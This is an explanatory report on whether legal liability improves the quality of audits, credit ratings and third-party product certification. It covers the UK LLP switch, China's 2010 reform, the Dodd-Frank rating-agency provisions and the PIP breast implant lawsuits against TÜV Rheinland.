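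Another change in state law points in a different direction. Under the "audit interference rule", a client's carelessness reduces the damages a negligent auditor owes only if that carelessness interfered with the audit. A company that carelessly let an employee steal for years could therefore recover its full loss from an auditor that negligently missed the theft. Between 2000 and 2015, some states rejected the rule, so careless clients had to bear more of their own losses and negligent auditors less.

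*Relative Liability Exposure for Negligence and Financial Reporting Quality*, by Hyun Jong Park and colleagues, found that clients in states where auditors' liability had fallen paid higher audit fees and became less likely to restate their accounts, according to a summary by the Fox School of Business. Lower liability for auditors should, on its own, have made audits worse, but the suggested explanation is that clients with more to lose demand better ones. Fewer restatements could also mean that people noticed fewer errors, but the rise in fees makes that less likely, since auditors with less liability had less reason to charge extra for legal risk.

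This qualification applies to any system in which the client pays for its own audit. The client decides how much auditing to buy, so its losses matter as well as the auditor's. But the result concerns errors that the client wanted to avoid. Managers who are hiding a fraud have no reason to buy a better audit, however much their company could lose.

### Protecting the partners' own money

In a traditional partnership, partners can lose their houses and savings because of a colleague's mistake. Lennox and Li give the example of a firm that has $50 million and owes $150 million in damages. The partners lose the firm's $50 million and may have to pay up to $100 million more from their personal wealth. In a limited liability partnership, the firm still loses its $50 million, but only the partner responsible for the bad audit has to contribute personal wealth.

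In theory, the change could make audits better or worse. Partners have less to fear from one another's mistakes, so they may spend less on training and on checking colleagues' work. But each partner also has more reason to be careful, because care now protects their own savings. In an ordinary partnership, a careful partner could still lose those savings through someone else's negligence.

British audit firms could limit their liability until an accounting scandal in the late 1920s. Lawsuits against them later surged, with the six largest firms going from three open claims in 1983 to 627 in 1993. In 2001 the law began to let audit firms form limited liability partnerships.

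Lennox and Li studied 95 British firms, of which 38 switched to the new form and 57 kept unlimited liability. Using data on 392,987 audits between 1999 and 2008, they compared the change at each firm that switched with the change over the same period at firms that didn't. This method accounts for permanent differences between the firms and for events that affected all of them, such as a recession.

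They found no significant change in audit quality. Firms that switched were about as likely as before to issue modified opinions, which contain a warning or a reservation. Abnormal accruals, which they could estimate for a smaller sample of 60,968 audits, changed by about 0.1 per cent of the client's assets, an amount statistically indistinguishable from zero. They also found no significant change in a separate test of accrual quality.

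Clients didn't seem to mind the change either. The firms that switched did not lose market share, and their fees rose by an estimated 1.2 per cent relative to the others, which could easily be chance. The margin of error runs from a fall of about 1.5 per cent to a rise of about 4 per cent, which rules out a large discount for accepting an auditor less exposed to liability.

The firms' mix of clients did shift toward public companies. In the year before the firms switched, public companies made up an average of 1.6 per cent of their clients and provided 5.8 per cent of their audit fees. Switching raised these shares by about 0.6 and 2.7 percentage points. Public companies are more likely to bring lawsuits, so the protected partners had apparently become more willing to take legal risks. They may not have audited any client less carefully. Risky companies still need auditors, so it isn't clear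 whether this shift harmed the public.

This is the strongest evidence that some reductions in liability do no harm, but it has limits. Firms chose whether to switch, and those planning to change how they worked might have been more likely to switch. About 97 per cent of the audits were of private companies, and outsiders seldom sue over such audits. The change also matters only if a claim exceeds the firm's wealth and insurance. Partners who thought such a claim very unlikely had little reason to behave differently once the law protected them.

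Studies of China generally find larger effects. In the early 2000s, some Chinese audit firms were partnerships with unlimited liability, while most were limited companies whose owners all had limited liability. *Auditors' Organizational Form, Legal Liability, and Reporting Conservatism* (Firth, Mo and Wong, 2012) examined 5,007 audits of listed Chinese companies from 2000 to 2004 and found that partnerships were more likely to issue modified opinions. Firms also issued fewer modified opinions after changing from partnerships into limited companies, which suggests that the difference didn't arise only because cautious auditors preferred partnerships.

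*Audit firm legal form and fraudulent financial reporting* (2010) covers listed companies in the same period and finds that fraud was more likely among clients of the limited companies than among clients of the partnerships. However, the partnerships audited only 10 to 15 per cent of listed companies, and dishonest managers may have avoided them. If so, some of the difference comes from who hired each kind of auditor rather than from how well the auditors worked.

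From 2010, China required all audit firms to become limited liability partnerships. This increased auditors' exposure, because negligent auditors lost the protection of a limited company. British firms, by contrast, had reduced their exposure by adopting a form with the same name. He, Pan and Tian (2016), in *Legal liability, Government intervention, and auditor behavior*, treated China's change as a natural experiment. Since the government imposed it, cautious firms couldn't simply choose to join the more exposed group.

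He et al. report that after the change, auditors issued more modified and going-concern opinions, allowed less manipulation of profits and charged higher fees. The effects were greater for local audit firms and for clients that local governments controlled. Clients' share prices rose in response to the reform, which suggests that investors expected the better audits, or the larger sums they could claim, to be worth more than the higher fees. Wang and Dou (2015), in *Does the transformation of accounting firms' organizational form improve audit quality?*, also found smaller abnormal accruals after the change. But the reform applied to the whole profession, so its effects are hard to separate from those of other changes in China during the same years.

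Lennox and Li give two possible reasons their results differed from the earlier Chinese ones. British partners remained personally liable for their own negligence, while Chinese owners of limited companies did not. China also had weaker institutions, so auditors there may have had fewer other reasons to be careful when liability fell. The 2010 reform fits both explanations, since it made negligent partners personally liable in a country where they had few other reasons to be careful.

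### Better warnings or just more of them?

Auditors can respond to the threat of lawsuits by investigating more thoroughly or by warning that almost every client might fail. Both responses increase the number of going-concern opinions, so researchers have to look at what happened to the companies afterwards to tell them apart.

Auditors' record of predicting failure is poor by this standard. According to *There's No Place Like Home*, studies repeatedly find that going-concern opinions precede only about half of bankruptcies. Auditors also make the opposite error, warning about companies that do not soon go bankrupt. *Are going-concern issues disclosed in audit reports associated with subsequent bankruptcy?* reports that of 2,921 US companies that received their first going-concern opinion between 1999 and 2015, only 16.8 per cent went bankrupt within a year.

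Most of the other warnings were not necessarily mistakes. A going-concern opinion expresses serious doubt about a company's survival and does not predict bankruptcy, so an auditor can be right to warn about a company with a 20 per cent chance of failing. Some companies also find a buyer or new lenders after the warning. But an unnecessary warning can frighten lenders and suppliers away from a sound company, and may even cause it to fail.

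To see why a simple count of warnings is misleading, suppose that 1,000 distressed companies include 100 that will go bankrupt within a year. Auditors warn about 300 of them and catch half of the bankruptcies, roughly matching the US figures above. The government then increases liability, and auditors issue 20 per cent more warnings. The table compares what happens if they have improved their tests with what happens if they simply pick 60 more companies at random:

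| | Warnings | Bankruptcies caught | Bankruptcies missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 300 | 50 | 50 | 250 |
| Better tests | 360 | 90 | 10 | 270 |
| Random extra warnings | 360 | 54 | 46 | 306 |

A study that counted warnings would find the same increase in both cases. Looking only at bankrupt companies would help, but even extra warnings issued at random would go to a few more companies that later fail. The best evidence of improvement would be a fall in misses (bankruptcies with no prior warning) without a comparable rise in false alarms (warnings about companies that survive).

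Few of the liability studies can show whether audits got better or worse overall. The study of 383 bankruptcies shows that auditors missed more of them after the 1995 Act, so the public lost some warnings. But it can't show whether healthy companies also received fewer unnecessary warnings. The higher rate of warnings in high-liability states and in China could reflect better detection, a lower threshold for warning, or both.

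*There's No Place Like Home* shows that auditors can issue more going-concern opinions without getting any better at spotting failing companies. Auditors in states where these warnings were already common tended to issue more of them, which produced more false alarms without reducing misses. The paper compares local habits, not liability, so it doesn't prove that the extra warnings in high-liability states were useless.

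Auditors' concern for a reputation for accuracy can even lead them to issue fewer warnings. US rules adopted in 2015 require audit firms to disclose which partner led each audit. Buslepp and McCarthy found that auditors became less likely to issue going-concern opinions afterwards, which they interpreted as consistent with partners caring more about their personal reputations. If clients and investors remember unnecessary warnings as well as missed failures, partners who want to protect their reputations will try to avoid both. Fewer warnings therefore don't necessarily mean that naming the partners made audits worse.

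### Reputation where hardly anyone sues

An audit failure serious enough to bring a lawsuit usually also damages the auditor's reputation, as CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Has Decreased Litigation Risk Changed U.S. Audit Firm Behavior?* points out. This makes it difficult to tell whether auditors fear being sued or losing their reputation. Japan in the 2000s helps separate the two motives, because investors there rarely sued auditors.

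ChuoAoyama was PwC's Japanese affiliate and one of the country's largest audit firms. It audited Kanebo, a cosmetics company whose managers had committed a massive accounting fraud. In 2006 the Japanese regulator suspended ChuoAoyama for two months. Skinner and Srinivasan (2012), in *Audit Quality and Auditor Reputation*, found that about a quarter of its clients left after the suspension. Larger companies and those with better growth prospects were more likely to leave, which makes sense if they needed investors' trust more.

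Numata and Takeda (2010), in *Stock market reactions to audit failure in Japan*, found that the share prices of ChuoAoyama's clients fell on news of its poor audits, probably because investors trusted the clients' accounts less. In the United States, such a fall might mean only that investors no longer expect a damaged audit firm to be able to compensate them, but that explanation hardly applies in Japan, where investors rarely sued auditors.

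The two studies show that clients and investors can punish a bad auditor without a court. However, some clients may have left ChuoAoyama because they needed an auditor who was allowed to work, whatever they thought of its honesty. The threat of losing its reputation also hadn't prevented the failure at Kanebo. Clients punished the firm only after the fraud became public and the regulator acted, so the reputational penalty depended on someone else discovering the problem.

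### Fewer lawsuits against US auditors

US auditors now have less to fear from investors than they did at the end of the 1990s. Honigsberg and colleagues collected federal securities class actions filed between January 1996 and June 2016, and found 540 instances in which investors had named an auditor as a defendant. The number of cases, and what auditors paid to settle them, changed as follows:

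| Cases filed in | Auditors named as defendants | Resolved cases in which the auditor paid | Total that auditors paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996–98 | 73 | 77% | $760 million |
| 1999–2001 | 97 | 70% | $876 million |
| 2002–04 | 137 | 60% | $1,375 million |
| 2005–07 | 67 | 54% | $260 million |
| 2008–10 | 86 | 35% | $275 million |
| 2011–13 | 67 | 38% | $21 million |

The totals leave out settlements whose size the parties didn't disclose, and a few of the latest cases were still open, but the fall is still very large. The biggest audit firms' share of the defendants also fell, from 82 per cent in 1996–98 to 35 per cent in 2011–13, when investors were often suing the auditors of Chinese companies listed in the United States.

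Payments peaked for cases filed seven years after the 1995 reform. Nine of the ten largest settlements were in cases filed between 1998 and 2003, a period that included the Enron and Tyco scandals. The Act may still have reduced auditors' exposure. If auditors expected fewer successful claims, they could have become more lenient and allowed many frauds so serious that investors' claims could meet even the stricter legal requirements.

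Better auditing could explain some of the later decline, since investors have less reason to sue if accounts are accurate. Honigsberg and colleagues tested this by looking at 793 severe restatements by US companies from 2002 to 2016, each of which cut profit by at least 10 per cent. Within a year, investors had sued the company's managers in about 10 per cent of cases and its auditor in about 2 per cent. Even in these cases, where the accounts had been badly wrong, the chance of a suit against the auditor fell by about 2 percentage points after 2011, allowing for the characteristics of the company.

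In the earlier example of an auditor deciding how much to test, damages gave the auditor no reason to test at all when people traced only 2 per cent of misses. The 2 per cent here matches that figure by coincidence, and some restatements do investors little harm. But the figure here suggests that chances this low are realistic, and large settlements do not prove that the average auditor has much to fear.

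The Supreme Court's decision in *Janus Capital Group v. First Derivative Traders* (2011) explains part of the decline. The Court held that, under the main federal fraud rule, only the person with "ultimate authority" over a statement has made it. Some federal courts had previously let investors sue auditors who took a substantial part in preparing a client's false statements. After *Janus*, investors suing auditors generally had to base their claims on the audit report itself.

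Honigsberg and colleagues compared the courts whose approach *Janus* changed most with courts that had already followed a stricter rule. They included only lawsuits filed before the decision, because investors might have brought different kinds of cases afterwards. In the courts most affected, judges dismissed more claims against auditors and settlements fell. The comparison used fewer than 60 cases, so it is better evidence that the ruling had an effect than of the effect's size. An earlier decision, in 2007, about how much evidence investors need at the start of a case had no consistent effect.

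It is harder to tell whether audits got worse as lawsuits declined. Severe restatements fell from 124 in 2006 to 37 in 2014, which suggests that accounts improved. But US inspectors found that auditors had gathered too little evidence in an average of 22 per cent of the audits inspected in 2005–10, and 28.5 per cent in 2011–16. Inspectors don't choose audits at random, so the rise may not mean that audits got worse. Inspections could also have kept auditors careful as the threat of lawsuits weakened.

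From 2002 to 2015, US auditors paid about $1.9 billion to settle the class actions in the study, only about 1 per cent of the roughly $179 billion they earned in audit fees. The settlement figure excludes legal costs, regulators' fines and claims in state courts. In 2008 an industry body, the Center for Audit Quality, put the total cost of litigation at about 15 per cent of firms' revenue. Even if that estimate was right, spending on lawyers deters careless auditing only if careful firms spend less.

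Investors still sue auditors. Applefeld and Jensen, in *2025 Developments for Auditor Regulations Under the US Securities Laws*, discuss private claims against auditors in 2025 and criticism in the Senate of a large firm's audits of several banks that collapsed in 2023. In *Lorenzo v. SEC* (2019), the Supreme Court took a broader view of who can be liable for securities fraud, so auditors' exposure may have risen somewhat since the period Honigsberg and colleagues studied.

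### China after the Kangmei judgment

While US auditors' exposure was falling, China made it much easier to recover money from them. A new securities law in 2020 let an investor-protection body sue on behalf of many small shareholders. In November 2021, a court in Guangzhou ordered Kangmei Pharmaceutical to pay investors about 2.46 billion yuan ($385 million) for false accounts. China Justice Observer's *Trial Judgment of China's First-Ever Securities Class Action Suit* (2021) reports that more than 50,000 investors took part.

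The court made Kangmei's auditor, Guangdong Zhengzhong Zhujiang, jointly liable for the entire sum, along with partners and accountants who had signed the reports. The firm eventually went bankrupt. Investors also began to recover money from other auditors. There were about 25 such cases in the years after 2020, worth around 5.6 billion yuan in total, compared with only two in the previous two decades.

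Yang, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Special representative actions, the insurance value of audits, and investor protection*, used the Kangmei judgment as a natural experiment to test the "insurance value" of audits. This is the value to investors of being able to claim against an audit firm if the accounts prove false, separate from the value of accurate information. A company's shares could become more attractive because its auditor is now more likely to compensate investors for a fraud, even if it is no more likely to prevent one.

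The Kangmei judgment's effect on audit quality will be hard to isolate because the new law, more lawsuits and stricter supervision all affected Chinese auditors at around the same time. It was also hard to predict how much auditors might have to pay. In another case, a court first held the audit firm Ruihua liable for 100 per cent of investors' losses, but an appeal court reduced this to 15 per cent in May 2021. In the laboratory, auditors worked less hard when penalties could be extreme than when penalties were more moderate but had the same average. The Kangmei judgment could therefore have frightened auditors into giving more warnings or dropping risky clients without persuading them to test accounts much more thoroughly.

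### How much the studies support

The evidence that liability influences auditors' reports is fairly strong, because it comes from different legal changes in different countries and the studies don't all have the same weaknesses. After the 1995 Act reduced liability, warnings fell for moderately stressed companies, where auditors had more leeway over what to report. The Chinese reform of 2010 increased liability, and warnings rose, as the theory predicts.

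There is less evidence that liability makes auditors better at finding problems. Lower accruals and more modified opinions could result from more investigation, but an auditor can also demand more cautious accounts without learning anything new about the client. The fall in restatements after some US states rejected the audit interference rule is closer to evidence of accuracy, but rejecting the rule increased the client's share of the risk.

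The contrast between Britain and China suggests that audit quality depends on whose money is at risk. British firms protected innocent partners without any measurable loss of quality, while Chinese auditors became less willing to issue critical reports when their firms' legal form also protected negligent partners. A legislature could therefore probably shield an auditor's blameless colleagues from liability with little harm to the public, as long as the firm and the partner who signs the report still have enough to lose.

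## What happened when credit rating agencies faced more liability?

Counting auditors' warnings is easier than finding out whether readers learned anything from them. With credit ratings, it is easier to test whether readers learned something, because a bond's price usually falls when investors learn something bad from a downgrade. In 2010 the US Congress made it easier to sue the agencies that publish ratings. Over the next two years, the agencies gave companies lower ratings than the companies' finances seemed to justify, and investors reacted less to downgrades.

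Ratings run from AAA, the safest, down to D, for a borrower that has defaulted. Investors call bonds rated BBB− or higher "investment grade" and the rest "speculative grade". Agencies once sold their ratings to investors. In the 1970s they began charging bond issuers instead, partly because photocopiers had made it easy for investors to copy reports, according to *Impact of the Dodd-Frank act on credit ratings* (Dimitrov, Palia and Tang, 2015). This closely resembles auditee-pays, since the issuer chooses and pays the agency and investors rely on the rating. But unlike an auditor, who mainly checks a company's past, an agency predicts its future, so a high rating followed by a default isn't necessarily a mistake.

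### Shopping for a rating

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks pooled thousands of home loans and sold investors mortgage securities, which entitled them to the repayments. A bank could ask several agencies how they would rate a security and then hire the one that would rate it highest. This practice, known as rating shopping, can inflate ratings even if every agency is honest. Suppose three agencies each have a 20 per cent chance of mistakenly rating a risky security AAA. If their mistakes are independent, there is a 49 per cent chance that at least one will do so, and the bank can hire that one. The same could happen with independent verification organizations (IVOs), the private bodies that several US bills would license to assess AI developers, if developers could choose among them.

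The agencies had reasons to give generous ratings, too. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* attributed inaccurate ratings to the agencies' drive for market share, pressure from investment banks, poor models and too few staff. The subcommittee found that the three largest agencies' combined revenues had doubled from less than $3 billion in 2002 to more than $6 billion in 2007, mostly from rating complex products. Some investors also wanted high ratings. Federal rules allowed certain institutions to buy only investment-grade securities, so a fund manager who wanted a security with a better return had little reason to complain that its rating was too generous.

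In 2006 Moody's gave AAA ratings to $869 billion of mortgage securities, and 83 per cent of them were later downgraded, according to the chairman of the official crisis inquiry (HuffPost, *FCIC Testimony*). But a downgrade does not always lead to a loss. Ospina and Uhlig calculated that AAA mortgage securities had lost only 2.3 per cent on average by 2013, and described their misrating as modest. That average includes securities from safer years than 2006, and a small share of the securities suffered most of the losses. Even 2.3 per cent is a lot for investments bought in the expectation of almost no losses, but the ratings may have cost investors less than the downgrades suggest.

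### Why investors rarely won

The agencies argued that their ratings were opinions, protected as free speech by the First Amendment. To defeat this argument, an investor had to prove that the agency knew its rating was false or recklessly disregarded its accuracy. *Civil Liability of Rating Agencies* (Sack and Wilderman, 2010) reports that by October 2010 investors had sued the agencies dozens of times over the collapse in subprime mortgages, and judges had dismissed most of the claims at an early stage. Carr argues that judges later became less receptive to the free-speech defence, in cases such as *Abu Dhabi v. Morgan Stanley*.

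The agencies were also exempt from Section 11, under which auditors must prove they weren't negligent. The law treats auditors as experts, and a company needs an expert's consent to include the expert's work in a registration statement. The Securities and Exchange Commission's (SEC) Rule 436(g) let a company quote a recognised agency's rating without that consent, and the agency did not become liable as an expert.

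The Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010 targeted both protections. Section 933 made it easier to start a fraud claim by letting an investor allege that an agency had knowingly or recklessly failed to investigate the security reasonably or to get reasonable verification from someone else. The investor no longer had to show that the agency disbelieved its own rating. Section 939G repealed Rule 436(g). The Act also let the SEC suspend or revoke an agency's registration for a class of securities if its ratings were inaccurate.

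### The agencies refuse

The repeal took effect on 22 July 2010, and the agencies refused to let issuers quote their ratings in registration statements. This mattered most for asset-backed securities, which repay investors from a pool of loans. SEC rules required issuers to disclose a security's rating if the sale depended on it, and they now needed the agency's consent to do so, which no major agency would give. Asset Securitization Report's *Ford Pushes Through with Offering Despite Problems in ABS Market* describes how the refusal derailed a $1.08 billion sale of securities backed by Ford car loans.

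The same day, SEC staff promised not to recommend enforcement action against issuers of asset-backed securities that left ratings out of the prospectus, and Ford's sale went ahead. The promise was supposed to last six months, but in November the SEC's *Ford Motor Credit Company LLC* (2010) extended it "pending further notice", because the agencies still refused to let issuers include their ratings and registered sales would otherwise have stopped. Issuers of ordinary corporate bonds did not have to disclose their ratings, so they could omit them without special permission.

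The Massachusetts Attorney General complained that the SEC was undermining what Congress had done. One alternative was to recognise new agencies that would accept liability, according to a summary of the complaint on Jim Hamilton's blog (2011). That might have worked eventually, but not in time for sales planned that week. More than a decade later, Americans for Financial Reform and other campaigners were still asking the SEC to withdraw its promise (*Letter Calling on the SEC to Rescind the 2010 Ford Motor Credit*, 2022). A petition described on Jim Hamilton's blog (2023) objected that the agencies profited from their ratings without bearing the risk.

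The agencies used a gatekeeper's power to refuse consent, but they did so to escape liability rather than to stop misconduct. The refusal worked because the market needed the agencies and all the large ones refused together. Auditors have accepted liability under Section 11 since 1933. An auditor that refused consent would lose the work, but the SEC's promise let the agencies go on earning fees for ratings that the prospectus didn't mention.

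Even if the SEC withdrew its promise, Section 11 would not apply to most of the market that failed in 2008. It covers only registered securities, and the SEC (2025) reports that no one has registered a sale of mortgage securities without government backing since June 2013. Issuers have sold nearly all of them to large institutions under an exemption called Rule 144A. They often say they avoid registration because they would have to disclose detailed information about each loan, so liability for ratings may have had little to do with their use of the exemption.

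### Were the new ratings more accurate?

Dimitrov and colleagues tested two predictions about the Act. If liability disciplined the agencies, they would do more research and their ratings would become more accurate. If it mainly made them defensive, they would lower their ratings regardless of their research, and investors would learn less from downgrades.

The study covered 26,625 ratings of US corporate bonds from January 2006 to May 2012, excluding those of financial companies. The agencies issued 18,606 of these ratings before the Act and 8,019 after it. Dimitrov and colleagues compared the ratings from the two periods, allowing for differences in companies' debts, profits, size and share-price volatility. They called a speculative-grade rating a false warning if the bond didn't default within a year. To measure how much investors learned from downgrades, they looked at how bond and share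 prices moved when an agency announced one.

They also compared industries. Earlier research by Becker and Milbourn had found that ratings from Moody's and S&P became less accurate as Fitch, their smaller rival, gained business and made their reputations less profitable. Moody's and S&P therefore had most to protect where Fitch was weak, and defensive ratings should have been most common there. The results were as follows:

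| Change after the Act | All industries | Industries where Fitch was weakest |
|---|---|---|
| Odds of a speculative-grade rating | 1.19 times as high | 2.27 times as high |
| Odds of a false warning | 1.84 times as high | 8.21 times as high |
| Average fall in bond price after a downgrade | From 1.02% to 0.65% | From 1.49% to 0.40% |
| Average fall in share price after a downgrade | From 2.46% to 1.25% | Smaller by 2.98 percentage points |

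Multiplying the odds of a speculative-grade rating by 1.19 would raise a 50 per cent chance to about 54 per cent. The reaction to upgrades did not change significantly.

Dimitrov and colleagues rejected the explanation that ratings fell because the agencies had stopped being too generous. Investors reacted less to downgrades, and the changes were greatest where Fitch was weak. A correction should have been greatest where Fitch was strong, because ratings had been more generous there. The researchers argued that the penalties were one-sided. An agency that gives an investment-grade rating to a company that then defaults can expect a lawsuit, but investors and regulators are unlikely to challenge a low rating for a company that survives.

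### How strong is the evidence?

The false-warning result adds less than it seems to. Defaults were rare, so nearly every speculative-grade rating counted as a false warning, and an agency that lowered its ratings was almost certain to produce more false warnings. Using a two-year period gave the same result but doesn't remove the problem. As with a going-concern opinion, a warning can be justified even if the company survives. The study also couldn't test whether agencies missed fewer defaults, because no investment-grade bond in the sample defaulted within a year.

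Before Dimitrov and colleagues allowed for companies' finances, the figures moved the other way, with the average rating rising from BB+ to BBB− and false warnings falling from 44.8 to 39.2 per cent of all ratings. Companies were recovering from the recession, so the finding means that their ratings improved less than their finances did. The agencies might have become stricter after the crisis even without a new law. They had also given lower ratings and more false warnings after the 2001 recession, but that change was not linked to Fitch's market share, and share prices did not react less to downgrades.

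The industry comparison is better evidence, although it covers only 11 industries. The difference between industries also grew as the Act neared passage, which is consistent with agencies responding to the expected law. But the comparison shows most directly that agencies were protecting their reputations. The crisis had damaged those reputations before Congress acted, so the study can't fully separate the effect of fearing lawsuits from the effect of fearing another scandal.

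The weaker reaction to downgrades has another possible cause. Companies normally can't give important information to selected outsiders before they tell the public, but rating agencies had an exemption, which the Act removed in October 2010. *Are Bond Ratings Informative?* (Ederington, Goh and colleagues) found that share prices stopped reacting significantly to rating changes after the exemption ended, while bond prices still reacted. Agencies may have had less private information to pass on. A study described in Oxford Business Law Blog's *Revision of Regulation FD under the Dodd-Frank Act* (2017) found that downgrades became more likely to follow companies' public earnings announcements, which also fits this explanation. However, the agencies said they would still get confidential information. The two legal changes came less than three months apart, so price reactions alone can't show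 which one mattered more.

Later research suggests that the agencies changed how they worked. *The Effect of Changes in Legal Liability on Credit Rating Agencies' Reliance* (2022) found that a company's accounts had to justify an upgrade for more quarters before the agencies granted one. This could reflect greater care, but an agency that worried only about ratings being too high would do the same. *Do Rating Agencies Apply Standards Consistently?* found that companies with the same rating became more alike after the Dodd-Frank Act, but that these more mechanical ratings carried less information. The Act also seems to have affected companies. *Unintended Consequences of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Rating Risk* (Arthur and Rabarison, 2021) found that low-rated companies borrowed and invested less than similar companies without ratings.

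Pressure on the agencies has sometimes made ratings more useful. Cheng and Neamtiu found that after the US accounting reforms of 2002, when regulators and investors were criticising the agencies over Enron, downgrades came sooner and ratings became more accurate. Critics then also complained about ratings that were too high, so pressure to avoid only one kind of error can sometimes lead to better research.

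### Was the threat real?

The agencies' exposure increased much less than Congress intended. They avoided Section 11 by refusing consent, and Langenbucher notes that the easier standard for starting a fraud claim had limited effect. In *What's (Still) Wrong with Credit Ratings* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2017), Partnoy mentions settlements with federal and state prosecutors but only "a handful of private investor lawsuits". Guo (2016) lists out-of-court settlements among the reasons the new standard was ineffective.

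But Dimitrov and colleagues' data end in May 2012, before anyone could know how rarely investors would use the new rules. The agencies' refusal to give consent shows that they took at least Section 11 seriously. The study is therefore a reasonable test of how they behaved when they expected more liability, but not of how years of successful lawsuits would have changed them. It also doesn't cover mortgage securities, whose ratings had been much too generous, so a push towards caution might have done more good there than it did for corporate bonds.

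### Penalties for only one kind of error

Like an auditor, an agency can issue more warnings without learning anything new. Suppose it loses L if it fails to warn about a bond that defaults, and F if it warns about one that survives, perhaps because the issuer takes its business elsewhere. If it thinks the chance of default is p, a warning is the cheaper choice when:

p × L > (1 − p) × F, or p > F ÷ (F + L)

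Raising L lowers the level of risk at which the agency warns. For example, suppose an agency rates 1,000 bonds. It correctly judges that 100 of them have a 20 per cent chance of default, 300 have an 8 per cent chance and 600 have a 1 per cent chance. If an unnecessary warning costs it $1 million, on average it will do as follows:

| Agency's loss from a missed default | Warns if risk is above | Warnings | Defaults missed | False alarms |
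|---|---|---|---|---|
| $9 million | 10% | 100 | 30 | 80 |
| $19 million | 5% | 400 | 6 | 356 |
| $199 million | 0.5% | 1,000 | 0 | 950 |

The agency has the same information in every row. In the bottom row it never misses a default, but it warns about every bond, so investors learn nothing from its warnings. The best penalty depends on how much harm each error does. If a false alarm costs the public $1 million and a missed default costs $10 million, the top row is best. If a missed default costs $30 million, the middle row is better. A larger penalty can therefore help when pressure from issuers has made an agency too generous, but it can do harm when the agency wasn't too generous to begin with.

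More research could reduce both kinds of error, but it costs money, and an agency that lowers a rating instead may lose very little business if the issuer has nowhere better to go. Penalizing false alarms as well would make defensive ratings less attractive, but it is hard to prove that any one warning was wrong, because a company with a 20 per cent chance of default will usually survive. Someone would have to check whether about a fifth of the companies defaulted across hundreds of similar ratings, which a court can't do when the case concerns a single bond.

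## What happens when a paid inspector misses a danger to life?

Investors usually know an audit or a rating exists and can decide how far to rely on it. People hurt by a faulty implant or a collapsing dam have often never heard of the company that certified it. Such disasters are too rare to study statistically, as researchers do with company accounts, so most of the evidence comes from individual cases. In four prominent cases, a manufacturer, a mine owner, a farm and a retailer each hired a private inspector that missed or played down a danger. Victims who sought money from the inspectors waited years, and some got nothing.

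### The PIP breast implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) was a French company that sold silicone breast implants around the world. To sell them in the EU, it needed a certificate from a notified body, an organisation that an EU state designates to certify that products meet EU rules. (Notified bodies will also certify some AI systems under the EU's AI Act.) PIP chose the German company TÜV Rheinland, which approved its quality system in 1997 and renewed the approval three times. In March 2004, TÜV Rheinland approved the design of the implants, 19 days after PIP submitted it.

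The design specified a medical gel from the supplier NuSil. From October 2002, PIP secretly filled many of its implants with industrial silicone instead. French inspectors discovered this in March 2010, and PIP went into liquidation two weeks later. The implants were prone to rupture early and the gel could cause inflammation, so health authorities in France and elsewhere advised women to have the implants removed. PIP's managers were later convicted of fraud.

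The bankrupt company could pay its victims very little. Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Prothèses PIP* reports that a court capped the company's insurance cover from Allianz at €3 million. Shared among 13,000 women, that would be about €230 each. Thousands of women therefore sued TÜV Rheinland, though they had no contract with it.

The strongest evidence against TÜV Rheinland came from PIP's purchasing records, which France's highest civil court, the Cour de cassation, described in *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023). PIP bought no NuSil gel in 2004, yet it made about 20,000 of the implants that year, as many as in the previous three years combined. It had deleted its purchases of the unauthorised gel from its computer records but hadn't invented NuSil purchases to replace them. TÜV Rheinland's auditors checked the purchasing department on their visits between November 2004 and February 2009, and one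 question to NuSil would have confirmed that something was wrong. An unannounced visit would also have exposed the fraud, because PIP's staff hid the unauthorised gel only when they knew the auditors were coming.

TÜV Rheinland replied that its job was to check samples of PIP's work against the approved procedures, not to reconcile its purchases with its production. That would have meant picking out one gel from many raw materials, calculating how much each product needed and allowing for old stock. It also argued that PIP's implants had ruptured about as often as other manufacturers' until late 2009. TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) points out that the criminal courts treated the company as a victim of PIP's fraud. These are reasonable answers to a small shortfall in purchases, which old stock might explain, but they are much less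 convincing for a whole year without any purchases, when production had risen sharply.

The auditors also played down problems they did find. A companion judgment, the Cour de cassation's *Pourvoi n° 22-11.541* (2023), concerns auditors from TÜV Rheinland's French affiliate, who carried out many of the visits. They recorded serious and repeated departures from the approved system in sterilisation and complaint handling. But they understated how much these mattered, recommended that PIP keep its certificate, and grew steadily closer to the company. PIP's certifier therefore missed one problem and softened its reports of others, failing on both parts of DeAngelo's definition of audit quality.

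### Opposite results in Germany and France

Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, received PIP breast implants in 2008 and later had them removed. She sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000, according to Brick Court Chambers' *Comfort for notified body in breast implant case* (2017). Germany's highest civil court asked the EU's Court of Justice what a notified body has to do. In February 2017, the Court of Justice held that a notified body has no general duty to make unannounced visits, test products or examine the manufacturer's business records. But if there is evidence that a product may not meet the rules, it must take all the steps necessary to fulfil its obligations.

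The Court of Justice also held that notified bodies exist to protect the people who use the products. This seems to answer Cardozo's argument in *Ultramares* that an auditor owes a duty of care mainly to its client. However, *Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (Palmer and Campbell, 2017) explains that the Court left each country to decide whether users can sue.

In June 2017 the German court decided that TÜV Rheinland had met its obligations. It had been entitled to rely on PIP's documents and did not have to check the contents of the implants itself. French courts have mostly decided the opposite, though they changed direction several times:

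| Date | French court | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| November 2013 | Toulon commercial court | TÜV Rheinland is liable and must make interim payments |
| 2015 | Aix-en-Provence appeal court | It was not at fault |
| October 2018 | Cour de cassation | The 2015 decision is overturned |
| February 2021 | Aix-en-Provence appeal court | It is liable |
| May 2021 | Paris appeal court | It is liable, but only from September 2006 |
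| May 2023 | Cour de cassation | It was at fault, but a court in Lyon must reconsider the damages |

After the first decision, TÜV Rheinland paid about 1,700 women €3,400 each, or €5.8 million in total, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Prothèses mammaires PIP*. The 2015 decision required the women to repay the money, but the Cour de cassation later overturned that decision (AP's *French Court Overturns Breast Implant Ruling*). In 2021 the Aix court ordered TÜV Rheinland to pay each plaintiff €3,000. DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021) puts the number of plaintiffs at more than 13,000, which would make the total about €39 million.

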